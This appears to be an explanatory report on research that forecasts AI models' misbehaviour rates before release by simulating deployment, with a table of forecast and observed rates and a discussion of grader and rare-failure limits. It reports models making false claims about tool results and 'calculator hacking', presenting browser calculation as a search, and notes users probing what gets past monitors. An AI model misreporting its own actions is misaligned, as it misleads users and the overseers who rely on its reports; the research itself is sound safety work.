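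In a separate set of conversations that had user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. A company that searched for this kind of harm among dissatisfied users would therefore tend to look at the wrong conversations.

### Forecasting rates before release

OpenAI has also tried to predict such rates before a model is released, which makes it possible to check the predictions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write another. A grader then marks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the same grader marks real traffic after the release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000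 replies:

| Behaviour | Forecast | After release | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| False claims about tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21, but OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5 across the releases.

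Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before the release. They revised them afterwards, when they had improved the simulation but had not yet looked at the results. Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than that assumption in 8 cases.

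The researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own later traffic, which let them separate the error caused by changes in what users asked from the error caused by differences between the simulation and the real product. The second was larger. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for a company replacing one model with another in the same product, but less informative about a new product, because the main study excluded business accounts, OpenAI's coding tool and API traffic.

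The WildChat results suggest that errors grow when the conversations come from elsewhere. For three GPT-5 models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Sheahan and Carroll, who analysed more models, found that errors for six behaviours related to agents and tools were about 37 times those for the other behaviours. The coding assistant's long sessions are closer to agent and tool use than to ordinary chat.

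The same grader produces the forecast and the result, so the two can agree even if the grader misses most of the misbehaviour. Their agreement shows that OpenAI can predict what its grader will mark, but checking whether the grader is right requires human labels.

Rare behaviours that nobody has thought of are harder still to rule out. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They calculated that any new kind occurring in more than 0.003% of replies, or about one in 35,000, would very probably have appeared at least ten times. Finding none rules out such behaviours only if the search catches everything that appears at least ten times, which they assumed. A similar search of simulated conversations supports this assumption, since it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly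 common.

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as in a stratified sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead estimates how likely each query in a small test is to produce a harmful answer, then uses the riskiest ones to predict how risky the worst query in a larger set will be. The forecasts worked for sets up to 1,000 times as large as the test. They depend on later queries resembling the earlier ones, which may not be true once people search for whatever gets past the monitor.
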